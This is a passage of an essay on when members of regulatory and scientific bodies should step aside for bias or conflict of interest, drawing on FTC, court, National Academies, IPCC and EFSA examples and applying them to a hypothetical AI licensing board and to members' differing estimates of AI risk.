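The two sides disagreed about what counts as the same case, and neither was entirely right. Much of the overlap in Wilson's comparison is background, such as how many people use Meta's apps, and has little bearing on whether this purchase would harm competition. The majority's point about the new name is even weaker. The majority's best evidence was that Meta had completed other acquisitions since Khan's arrival without an FTC challenge, which suggests that she was not committed to blocking them all.

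But the majority also relied on *Cement Institute*'s "irrevocably closed" wording, which makes it much harder to disqualify an official than *Cinderella*'s "in some measure". Under *Cinderella*'s wording, a disinterested observer could easily think that someone who had asked the FTC to stop Facebook buying promising products had already partly judged its purchase of one. Pankey's advice therefore seems the better reading of *Cinderella*, and following it would have done little harm, because three other commissioners could have heard the case. No court decided the point. A federal judge refused to block the purchase, and the FTC dropped its in-house case before Khan had anything to judge.

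The majority had blacked out the ethics advice in Wilson's dissent, so the public didn't learn what Pankey had recommended until June 2023. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, told Bloomberg that the agency's commissioners had always followed such advice, although it isn't binding. It then emerged that Pankey owned between $15,001 and $50,000 of Meta stock. The Revolving Door Project's *Letter To IG Katsaros on DAEO Pankey* (2023) asked the FTC's inspector general to investigate. The question was serious because her holding was above the $15,000 that section 208's exemption allows in a case about a named company, though she would have broken the law only if her advice had a direct and predictable effect on the stock. In a statement on the FTC website, Khan and two fellow commissioners defended Pankey as honest and dedicated. Her shares are a reason to read the memo sceptically, but anyone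 could check its reasoning against Khan's public statements.

### Investigating first and judging later

Someone who has never criticised a company in public may still have reached a conclusion about it in an earlier job. Before Dixon joined the FTC as chairman, he was chief counsel to a Senate subcommittee that investigated drug prices, and he questioned witnesses about the antibiotic tetracycline. At the FTC he then helped decide that five companies had fixed its price. In *American Cyanamid v. FTC* (1966), a federal appeals court held that he should not have taken part, because he had investigated many of the same facts about the same companies. The majority in Khan's case said this ruling did not apply to her because she could not have investigated a deal that did not yet exist.

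The Supreme Court was more willing to let one body both investigate and judge. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, and planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. Larkin argued that the people who had investigated him could not also judge him. The Court unanimously disagreed. It relied on the usual presumption that officials act properly, and noted that a judge who finds enough evidence to issue an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial. Finding grounds for a hearing does not commit anyone to a result, although the Court accepted that the facts of a particular case might show too great a risk of bias.

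*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) was such a case. In the 1980s Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, approved his office's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Castille later became chief justice of Pennsylvania. In 2012 a judge set aside the death sentence after finding that the trial prosecutor had withheld evidence. Castille refused to step aside from the appeal, and in 2014 his court unanimously reinstated the sentence.

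The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Castille's participation was unconstitutional, because a judge may not sit if he earlier had "significant, personal involvement" as a prosecutor in a critical decision in the same defendant's case. The rule applied even though nearly 30 years had passed and his vote had not decided the result. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that Castille had decided whether to seek a death sentence as a prosecutor but had considered a different question as a judge, a claim about withheld evidence. The majority's answer is more persuasive, because finding that his own office had cheated would have reflected badly on a prosecution he had approved.

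Suppose a member of the AI licensing board used to work at a government institute, where he led the team that tested Acme's newest model. He reported that the model completed a simulated cyberattack in 12 of 100 attempts. Acme has now applied for a licence and claims that his team made the attack unrealistically easy.

*Withrow* suggests that the board could lawfully use the same staff to test and license models. *Williams* does not quite apply, since a tester measures what a model does and isn't trying to win a case against its maker. If he had also recommended that the government refuse the licence, he would be closer to Castille's position. *American Cyanamid* fits best, because the board will be deciding on facts he investigated about the same company. He would have to judge whether his own experiment was sound, and accepting Acme's argument would mean admitting a mistake in front of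 his colleagues.

He should therefore stand aside from this application. A look-back period would not help, because loyalty to an employer may fade with time, but a person's earlier finding remains their own. The board can still use his knowledge by calling him as a witness. He can explain how the test worked and let Acme question him, which would be fairer to Acme than having him defend the test behind closed doors. A junior engineer who had only kept the computers running during the test could probably sit on this application. He could probably sit too when Acme applies to license a later model that other people have tested.

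### Four sentences about Acme

Suppose the board has opened a hearing on whether Acme hid a failed safety test and should lose its licence. A member has published one of these sentences:

| Sentence | Published before she joined the board | Published while the board was hearing the case |
|---|---|---|
| "AI companies, Acme included, release models they don't understand." | May sit | May sit, but should have kept quiet |
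| "Acme's safety reports have misled people before." | May sit if she meant a different episode | Stand aside |
| "No regulator should let Acme release another model." | Stand aside | Stand aside |
| "Acme hid the failed test and deserves to lose its licence." | Stand aside | Stand aside |

The first sentence names Acme, but the accusation in it also applies to Acme's competitors. An observer could not tell from it what the member thinks happened to the test.

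The second statement concerns Acme's character, and a member who believes it may be slower to trust the company's witnesses. But judges regularly hear cases involving people they have ruled against before, and a record of misleading reports may be a matter of fact. If she published the statement during the hearing, she would be attacking the company's honesty while it was giving evidence to her, much as Wells did.

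The third statement is the hardest to judge, because it resembles what Khan said about Facebook, and two FTC commissioners thought Khan could sit. The member doesn't mention the failed test, but she says what result she wants in any case about Acme's licence, whatever the evidence. If she had since voted to license another Acme model, that would be good evidence that she had changed her mind, and the board could reasonably let her sit.

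The fourth statement is a verdict on both the facts and the penalty, so she should stand aside even if she wrote it as a journalist and later promised to listen. She could still hear cases about other companies and help write a general rule on reporting failed tests.

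## Whether a scientific opinion can be a conflict of interest

Suppose the licensing board asks a scientific panel whether the safety test that Acme failed is reliable, and one of the panel's members invented the test. She owns no shares and earns nothing from it, but she has defended it in print for years and other scientists call it by her name. Some scientific bodies would let her take part in the discussion, and others would send her out of the room. Nearly all would accept a colleague who thought the test was good but had nothing to do with it.

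### Bias and conflict at the National Academies

The US National Academies, whose committees advise the American government, have long distinguished between conflict of interest and bias. Under their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), a conflict required an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. Bias was a leaning that came from intellectual convictions or close association with a group. A relevant conflict kept a scientist off a committee unless the Academies found it unavoidable and disclosed it. Bias usually didn't keep a scientist off, and the Academies balanced it by choosing members with different leanings.

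The category of bias was surprisingly wide. An aerospace company's employee could join a broad study of future space missions, because the company had only a general business interest in the subject. The Academies wanted such people for their knowledge of industry, but did not let them represent it.

The policy made an exception for anyone "totally committed to a particular point of view" and unwilling to consider evidence against it. The exception covered anyone whom others could reasonably perceive as unwilling, so it was easier to apply than the American courts' closed-mind test. A fixed position could also become a conflict if the scientist had a duty to defend it, for instance as the current president of a professional society that shared it. Lord Hoffmann had a similar tie through his post at Amnesty's charity.

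When the National Academies adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy in September 2021, the watchdog group POGO (2021) complained that it still let people with problematic interests and relationships serve. The Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised in January 2025, bars candidates only for current financial conflicts, with rare exceptions. Candidates must also list publications and public statements from the past five years, including speeches and social media posts, that take a position on an issue central to the committee's work, but the form has no question about whether they could change their minds. The Academies disclose relevant publications when they form the committee and again in its report.

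The candidate who signed the letter calling for a halt to AI development would therefore have to list it if she joined a committee on that subject, but signing it would not make her ineligible.

The National Academies' separate *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) covers the boards that oversee the Academies' own programmes. In one of its examples, a board is considering a proposed study of fuel-efficiency rules for cars, and a member has recently written an opinion piece arguing that fuel efficiency is the wrong priority. She must tell her colleagues about the article so that they can consider it when weighing her views, but she can still participate fully in the decision.

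### The legal duty of balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balanced points of view on agencies' own committees, but its requirements for the Academies are looser. Since 1997, section 15 of the Act has applied to Academies committees that work under an agreement with a federal agency. The agency may not use a committee's advice unless the Academies have made their best efforts to avoid conflicts of interest and to appoint a membership that is "fairly balanced as determined by the Academy". The Academies must also publish the members' names and short biographies and let the public comment.

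Section 15 leaves the Academies to judge their own committees' balance and doesn't mention points of view. Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, described a review of 21 Academies committees by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group. The review found direct conflicts among 56 of 320 members, or 18%. CSPI nevertheless believed that Congress had required the Academies to balance points of view, and it reported serious breaches of both this requirement and the rule on conflicts.

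Courts have given little guidance on what balance means under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit ruled against consumer groups that had complained that a federal committee on microbes in food had no consumer advocates. The three judges each wrote a separate opinion, and one thought the Act gave courts no usable standard for deciding whether a committee was balanced.

The National Academies set up a committee to examine whether government-funded science still needed monkeys and other primates, and whether other methods could replace them. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* reported that ten of the 13 members had used animals in research. Only three had expertise in the alternatives, and two of those three also used animals. The institute, which campaigns on behalf of animals, objected that the Academies had flagged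 members' ties to companies but not primate researchers' stake in their own careers.

The institute has a point, because a finding that laboratories could manage without primates would make some members' skills less valuable, even if they owned no shares. But adding specialists in the alternatives would bring in people with the opposite stake, and a committee of only people with no stake would know little about either method. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* warns that vigorous screening for bias can lead organisers to choose members merely for their neutrality, or to pass over better-qualified ones.

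It can also give a report's opponents a way to attack the panel. In 2026 a 15-member Academies panel was studying how far climate change worsens particular disasters, a question that matters in lawsuits against oil companies. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) found that an opposition research firm had sent at least nine records requests to panel members' universities, seeking members' internal communications and any emails with outside academics and lawyers. Two people left the panel under the scrutiny. The report was out by mid-July, when *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* (Berwyn, 2026) covered it.

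Such requests might uncover something the public should know, such as a panel member's paid work for one side's lawyers. More often, they will uncover strong opinions expressed in private, and a body that treated strong opinions as conflicts of interest would have to remove every member found to hold one.

### Sincere belief at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) based its approach partly on the National Academies' policy. After errors were found in the IPCC's fourth assessment report, an outside review advised it to consider several features of that policy. According to an IPCC background paper, these included distinguishing strong points of view from conflicts of interest and judging how far authors would be reviewing their own work.

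The IPCC adopted the distinction between holding a view and having a conflict of interest. Under its current policy, amended in summer 2024, a conflict exists where someone could "secure a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions (IPCC, 2024). A person who sincerely holds a view and doesn't stand to gain from it personally has no conflict. The people choosing authors should account for such views by making sure that each team includes different perspectives.

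But the policy has no general rule against authors assessing their own studies. Such a rule would be hard to apply to the IPCC, because its reports cover a vast literature and the leading researchers wrote much of it. Under the policy's narrower safeguard, someone who helped write a report should avoid approving its text on behalf of a government.

The policy is less clear about reputation. Its general definition of a conflict includes any current "professional, financial or other interest" that could significantly impair a person's objectivity, which seems to cover a scientist's reputation. But the next paragraph requires a material gain, which seems to exclude reputation. A review by IPCC (2026) listed a clearer definition of conflicts of interest among the changes that would help.

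The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national academies, takes a similar position in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026 version). It accepts that a panel may need one strong view to balance another. Panel members sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts, but the statement leaves out bias because the partnership considers it too subjective to judge. The academies that nominate candidates must still judge bias by considering whether a candidate has ever taken a position that raises doubts about their ability to accept and respect different views.

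### Reviewing one's own work at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, has a much stricter rule. Under its decision on competing interests, which took effect in March 2025, any expert who reviews their own work has a conflict of interest (EFSA, 2025). "Work" includes papers, data, studies and scientific opinions, except those that EFSA's own groups have adopted.

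The consequences depend on how much of the panel's task concerns the expert's own work. If an expert's paper is one of many that a panel must review, the expert can join the panel, and even chair it, but must miss the discussion of that paper. If the paper is the main or only subject of the panel's task, the expert can't join at all. The rule has no time limit, whereas most of EFSA's restrictions on former jobs and consultancies end after two years. It doesn't cover work by the expert's family.

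EFSA also rules out experts who currently work in the food industry or own shares in a company that its work affects. It does the same for experts who get more than 25% of their research funding in the panel's field from private sources.

EFSA, however, is no stricter than the Americans about mere belief. It defines an interest as an objective relationship between an expert, or their close family, and something outside them, such as a company, an organisation or a product. An opinion about whether a sweetener is safe is not such a relationship. But EFSA would exclude an expert for having written the main study of the sweetener, whatever the study concluded.

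EFSA can still invite an excluded person as a "hearing expert", who can present a topic and answer questions but may not draft the opinion, join the discussion of it or vote. Hearing experts must declare their interests, and EFSA publishes the declarations without screening them. It can also grant waivers to members of its working groups and peer-review meetings, but only if the person's expertise is essential, nobody else suitable is available, and a hearing would not be enough.

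### The case for the concept

Researchers in medicine have argued for years about whether rules like EFSA's should be called conflict-of-interest rules. The dispute is partly about guidelines, in which panels of doctors recommend treatments based on published studies. Usually, some of the doctors on a panel wrote the studies it relies on.

*The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (Guyatt et al., 2010) describes a new policy that gave financial and intellectual conflicts equal weight in the American College of Chest Physicians' guidelines on drugs that prevent blood clots. The policy defined an intellectual conflict as academic activity that could attach someone to a point of view and so distort their judgement about a particular recommendation. The important examples were writing an original study that bore directly on the recommendation and holding a peer-reviewed grant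 for such a study. Conflicted experts could help collect and interpret the evidence, but only members without important conflicts could decide the recommendation. A specialist in research methods, also without important conflicts, led each chapter.

The argument for this policy has three premises, and critics can answer each:

1. *Scientists become attached to conclusions they have published.* Many do, but some revise their views, and a scientist can be just as attached to a conclusion that someone else published.
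2. *That attachment can distort a recommendation as seriously as money can.* The evidence for money is much better. An author may also favour a study because it is good, which the author is well placed to know.
3. *A panel can use authors' knowledge without giving them a vote.* Whoever interprets the evidence can shape the recommendation before anyone votes, so the separation may achieve less than it promises.

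The policy also proved hard to enforce. Neumann and colleagues (2013) found that compliance with the rule was low when the clot-prevention panel voted anonymously. A chair cannot enforce abstentions in a secret ballot, so a panel with this rule needs open ballots or a list of who may vote on each question.

### The case against it

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, objected to the whole category. They did not deny that beliefs and backgrounds influence science. They thought that research teams should deal with that influence through diverse membership and sound methods, and should keep the term "conflict of interest" for interests that they can disclose, manage and eliminate. Their argument and the replies to it run roughly as follows:

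| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| Everyone has beliefs, training and personal commitments, so having them cannot be a conflict | Everyone has beliefs, but only one person on the panel may have invented the test under review |
| Nobody can sell these interests, and excluding people for them could mean discriminating against them for who they are | A rule can apply to something a person did, such as writing a particular study, and leave religion, politics and background alone |
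| Strong evidence shows that money biases research, and there is little comparable evidence about other interests | Few researchers have looked, partly because reputations are harder to count than payments |
| Treating every interest as a conflict draws attention away from money, which suits companies | A body can have strict rules on money and a separate, narrower rule on reviewing one's own work |

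I find the last premise the most persuasive. If a form asks about shares, consultancies, political opinions, research methods and friendships, nearly everybody will declare something. A member who owns €500,000 of stock in the company under review may then look little different from a colleague who once wrote an enthusiastic article about it. This is a good argument against a broad category of intellectual conflict, but a much weaker one against a rule that applies only to people judging their own studies.

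Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2018) answered this side of the debate in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. Their first premise is that there is no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial conflicts. This looks right on Dennis Thompson's definition, since he counted a desire for professional advancement as a secondary interest alongside income. But that doesn't show that a belief is also a secondary interest. The desire for a promotion could compete with a scientist's goal of finding the truth, whereas the belief that a test works is a view about what the truth is.

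They also hold that financial and reputational conflicts differ little in practice. That seems too strong, because the inventor of a test can't give up that role the way a shareholder can sell shares. This difference affects the choice of remedy, but it doesn't show that reputation is harmless.

Their remaining premise is that financial and non-financial interests become entangled. A famous result can bring grants, a better job and consulting fees, so a scientist defending her reputation may be defending her income too. Bero and Grundy could reply that strict rules on money would then catch many of the worst cases. Those rules would still miss a professor with a permanent post and no outside income who has spent 20 years building one theory.

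### Whether authors favour their own conclusions

No study appears to have compared the votes of panel members who had published on a question with those of colleagues who hadn't, as the FDA voting studies did for financial interests. The closest evidence is about whole panels.

*Author's Specialty and Conflicts of Interest Contribute to Conflicting Guidelines for Screening Mammography* (Norris et al., 2012) compared 12 guidelines on breast screening for women in their forties, with 178 physician authors in total. Eight guidelines recommended routine screening and four did not. Guidelines were more likely to recommend it if their lead author had published more in recent years on diagnosing and treating breast disease (p = 0.02). Primary care doctors made up 38% of authors on the guidelines that recommended routine screening and 90% on those that didn't.

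Twelve guidelines is a small sample, and the study can't separate the effect of belief from the effects of reputation or money. Doctors who think screening saves lives may choose to work on breast disease, and some specialists earn money from screening. The study still suggests that an organisation can affect a guideline's recommendations by choosing which specialists write it.

Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) used far more data, covering about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant's field if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Reviewers favoured applications in their own field, but they were also better at recognising which of those were good. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with more impartial reviewers could have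 led to worse funding decisions. But these reviewers were judging other people's projects, so the result supports keeping specialists on a panel more than it supports letting them judge their own papers.

### The inventor of the test

Take the scientist who invented the test that Acme failed, and suppose her original paper reported that the test caught 90 of 100 models that researchers had built to hide a dangerous skill. A second team tried the test on a similar set of models and caught only 60. The inventor says the second team gave each model too few attempts. If the panel agrees with her, the board can go on relying on the test. If it sides with the second team, it will be concluding that the test she is known for misses 40 of every 100 dangerous models instead of 10.

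She may well be right about the second team's mistake, and nobody understands the test better. But the disagreement depends on a judgement about how many attempts are enough, and she has a strong reason to prefer one answer.

What the member could lose separates three cases that the phrase "intellectual conflict" runs together:

- **Mere belief.** A colleague has read both papers and thinks the original is right. If the panel disagrees, he was mistaken about a test, and his career goes on as before.
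- **Reputation at stake.** The inventor could lose standing, citations and perhaps future grants, although nobody pays her for the test.
- **Money at stake.** The inventor also holds a patent, and companies pay her to use the test. The board's acceptance of it would raise her income.

Patent-holders are common enough on scientific panels to need a rule. Thorstensen's *Patent-holders on expert committees* found them in the IPCC's writing teams, especially on infrastructure, industry and transport, and concluded that their presence increased the risk of bias. EFSA counts a patent as an interest even if it earns nothing.

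The four sets of rules would treat these members differently:

| Rules | Believes in the test but had no part in it | Invented it; one of 30 tests under review | Invented it; main subject of the review | Invented it and holds a paying patent; main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 2003 | May serve | May ordinarily serve | Should not serve, but may give information | Should not serve, but may give information |
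| IPCC | May serve | Probably may serve | Unclear, because reputation is not a material gain | Conflict to resolve before serving |
| EFSA | May serve | May serve, but misses the discussion of her test | Excluded, but may be a hearing expert | Excluded, but may be a hearing expert |
| Guyatt and colleagues | May take part fully | No part in the recommendation on her test | May help with the evidence, but not the recommendation | May help with the evidence, but not the recommendation |

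EFSA's approach seems best in the inventor's case. As a hearing expert, she could explain why she thinks the second team went wrong, and the panel could ask her why her own paper didn't specify a minimum number of attempts. She would then leave, and people who didn't invent the test would decide. The panel would lose very little of her knowledge, and if it were reviewing 30 tests, she could stay for the other 29.

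Guyatt and colleagues' version would let her help interpret the evidence. That is a mistake in a case like this one, where the whole dispute is about how to interpret two experiments, because the other members would have little left to decide afterwards.

An own-work rule can also be too strict. The fourteenth of 20 authors on the original paper, who only checked the statistics for one table, has far less at stake than the inventor, but EFSA's rule treats them the same. A panel could reasonably let the minor author stay once he has declared the paper, particularly if he has since criticised the test in print.

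The gap is harder to close for rivals. Suppose one panel member invented the test under review, and another invented a competing test that the board would probably adopt if the panel rejected hers. EFSA's own-work rule doesn't apply to him because the panel isn't reviewing his work, and he might earn nothing from his test. But rejecting her test would still help his reputation and damage hers. The Hopveus judgment doesn't settle his case, because it relied on a company's commercial interest in a rival drug. If the panel asks her to leave the room, it should ask him to leave too.

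## Members with strong views on AI risk

A panel can send the inventor of a test out of the room while it discusses her test, but recusal doesn't work for a member whose opinion bears on nearly everything the panel does. The candidate who signed the letter calling for a halt to AI development presumably thinks AI has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. Another applicant for the licensing board may think that chance is close to zero and that the letter was hysterical.

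The argument for keeping both of them out runs as follows:

1. The member has a very high or very low estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.
2. That estimate will settle the member's votes.
3. The body needs neutral judges.
4. Therefore the member should not sit.

People who use this argument usually have only one of the two applicants in mind. If it works, it excludes both.

### What one number leaves out

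In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its paper *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a sceptical group of 11, nine of them "superforecasters" with unusually good records of predicting world events, and a concerned group of 11 specialists. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100 at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

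The two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

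Many of the sceptics also thought their own estimates of extinction were worryingly high. Someone who puts the risk at one in 800 might well vote for strict testing, while someone who puts it at one in five might think the model under review is too weak to hurt anyone. The first premise is therefore true of many candidates, but a board can learn less from it than it might expect. To know how a candidate's estimate will affect her work, the board has to ask what outcome the estimate covers and by what date.

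### Whether the estimate decides the vote

The second premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the board must decide whether to license a model that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Before any testing, a sceptical member puts the chance that it has this ability at 1%, and an alarmed member puts it at 50%. The model then fails a test. Both members agree that a failure is 20 times more likely if the model has the ability than if it doesn't.

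Each member revises their estimate by converting it to odds and multiplying by 20. The sceptic's 1% is odds of 1 to 99, which become 20 to 99, or about 17%. The alarmed member's 50% is odds of 1 to 1, which become 20 to 1, or about 95%. They still disagree, although both responded to the evidence in the same way.

Whether members with different views on AI risk vote differently depends on how sure they must be that a model is dangerous before refusing it a licence. If licensing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as refusing a safe one, a member who wants to minimise expected harm should refuse when they think the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

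Members also have to respond to good news. Suppose the test fails 80% of models that have the ability and 4% of those that don't, which gives the ratio of 20. A model without the ability is then 4.8 times as likely to pass as one with it. After a pass, the sceptic's estimate falls to about 0.2% and the alarmed member's to about 17%.

| Refuse the licence above | Member | If the model fails the test | If the model passes |
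|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Sceptical | Refuse (17%) | License (0.2%) |
| 10% | Alarmed | Refuse (95%) | Refuse (17%) |
| 50% | Sceptical | License (17%) | License (0.2%) |
| 50% | Alarmed | Refuse (95%) | License (17%) |

With a threshold of 10%, the alarmed member votes the same way whether the model passes or fails, while the sceptic's vote depends on the result, so they agree only if it fails. With a threshold of 50%, the sceptic's vote is the fixed one, and they agree only if the model passes. Whichever member's vote is fixed looks as if it had been decided in advance, although neither member has changed how they reason.

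More evidence can bring the two members to the same decision. A second failed test would raise the sceptic's estimate from 17% to 80%, high enough to refuse a licence at either threshold. A second pass would lower the alarmed member's estimate to about 4%, low enough to grant one at either. The tests have to be independent, because running the same flawed test twice adds much less evidence.

A member who puts the probability that a model is dangerous at exactly 0% or 100% will not change that estimate, whatever the evidence. A failure that multiplies the odds of danger by 20 leaves odds of zero at zero, and a member who is certain that the model is dangerous will explain away every pass. This is the numerical equivalent of a closed mind in the legal tests. An extreme estimate short of certainty can still change. Five independent failures would raise even a one-in-a-million estimate to about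 76%.

A member's open-mindedness depends on how she revises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and starting at 1% or 50% doesn't show that she will revise it badly. But when evidence is thin, as it often is for new AI models, her starting estimate can still decide her vote. The second premise is therefore true for only some of the votes that depend on how dangerous something is. It doesn't apply to other votes, such as whether a company filed its safety report on time, because an estimate of catastrophe has little bearing on them.

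### How far views on AI risk move

Real people may not revise their estimates as neatly as the two members in the example. The 22 participants in the institute's debate spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. In the results, published in 2024, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than their opponents' arguments had changed their minds.

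These changes are tiny. Someone who goes from 25% to 20% is responding as if they had seen evidence about 1.3 times as likely in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one. Someone who goes from 0.10% to 0.12% is responding as if they had seen evidence 1.2 times as likely in a world with a catastrophe as in a world without one. The failed test in the example had a ratio of 20.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute found deeper differences. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a cleverer species, such as humans, has often wiped out less clever ones. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the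 journal version of the study, treats the result as a sign that getting opponents to work together has limits.

That is discouraging for anyone who expects a divided panel to reach agreement by talking. But the participants were discussing events as distant as 2100, which no experiment could settle, whereas a licensing board can test the model it is judging. The institute also recruited people because they disagreed. It found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. People with less settled views might have changed them more.

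*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives some reason to think that evidence could eventually change strong views on AI risk. It mapped the arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that prominent optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast. Most of the disagreement concerned forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and relatively little was moral. Forecasts, unlike moral principles, can be tested against events. However, the arguments people make on a podcast may not be the ones that convinced them.

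Newcomers are much easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Among people who knew little about it beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Experts tended to lower theirs, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. The audience as a whole left more confident, including people whose estimates hadn't changed. The survey doesn't show whether the newcomers' estimates became more accurate, or how long the effect lasted.

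How people hear the evidence may matter as much as what they believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Some heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, and others heard a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. The judges' final answers correlated more strongly with the facts after a debate (0.41) than after hearing the adviser (0.20). An adviser that agreed with a judge tended to reinforce the judge's belief, correct or not, and judges often resisted one that disagreed. A board with some members who put the risk from AI at 1% and others at 50% might therefore do better to have its staff argue both sides of a test result than to give everyone the same briefing.

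Two readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary discussed why the concerned group relied on long arguments. One suggested that someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain more than someone who expects past trends to continue. The other thought this was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that AI safety researchers may be biased judges of their own arguments. This reader reasoned that the researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history and so have a lot to lose by changing their minds, whereas a superforecaster who raises their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% or 3% loses almost nothing.

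It is reasonable to suspect bias in people who have built careers on the danger of AI, because they have a reputation to protect, as the inventor of a test does. But so does a scientist who has spent ten years telling audiences that fears about AI are absurd, and who would also find it embarrassing to retreat. Superforecasters are probably not typical of the dismissive candidates a government would consider.

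### Who would count as neutral

The third premise is less obvious than it sounds, because it is hard to say which estimate is neutral. The midpoint between 1% and 50% is 25.5% if the board averages the percentages, but only about 9% if it takes the geometric mean of the odds. A member who says she has no idea still has to vote, and in voting she will act as though the chance were above or below the threshold.

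A government could exclude everyone whose estimate of the risk is above 10% or below 1%. Judging by each group's median at the start of the 2023 debate, this rule would have removed at least six of the 11 participants in each group. The institute chose those people for their disagreement, so the rule would exclude a smaller share of experts in general. But it would still be odd to disqualify a superforecaster for an estimate of 0.9% and not for one of 1.1%.

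The alternative is to appoint people who have never thought about the question. Their neutrality might not last long, as the Harvard survey suggests, since one event moved most of the newcomers in the same direction. If a company's staff gave the first briefing instead, newcomers might move just as far the other way. Whoever chose the first speaker would then have more influence than an opinionated colleague, whom everyone knows to be wary of.

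An oversight body needs members who treat companies alike and listen to evidence. These are two of the meanings of impartiality that Justice Scalia distinguished, and neither requires a moderate estimate of AI risk. The third premise is true in these senses, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

### Paul Christiano and the American institute

In March 2024 the US Commerce Department was preparing to appoint Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on catastrophic AI risk, to its new AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists had threatened to resign. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism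 and longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that officials had rushed the hiring.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists answered that the president's order on AI had given the institute work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also sympathised with the staff, telling VentureBeat that the agency was trying to set up tests for hypothetical risks, unlike its usual careful measurement, and that the secretary should reconsider if one appointment would drive away some of her best scientists.

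The size of the revolt is unclear. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources. A commenter in *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, a thread on an effective altruism forum, suggested that perhaps only those two people were unhappy, but the forum's users had their own reasons to play the story down.

The department went ahead with the appointment, and Christiano became head of AI safety in April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He was one of five people who joined the leadership on the same day.

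The reported complaint was more about a movement he was associated with than about anything he had said. Under the reasoning in *Helow*, association alone would not show that he shared every opinion in the movement, let alone that he would misreport a test. His critics would have had a better objection if they had identified a test he was likely to design badly because of his beliefs.

### Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the European panel

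The European Commission reports that the members of the EU's scientific panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as their chair. He directs a programme on AI safety and governance at the University of Cambridge and works on global catastrophic risks with its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to his forum profile (Sean_o_h). The colleagues who nominated him therefore knew of his interest in catastrophic risk.

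He seems to have drawn little public objection personally. The complaint in Brussels was broader and came earlier. In March 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe was gaining influence over a rival tradition concerned with human rights. Such influence could affect how the EU regulates AI companies.

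The panel's early agenda partly answers that worry. At its November 2026 meeting, the panel discussed work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control, according to the European Commission. The list leans towards large-scale dangers, but the panel's job is to advise on the most general AI models, and a chair with different interests would also have started from the AI Act, which singles out "systemic" risks for those models.

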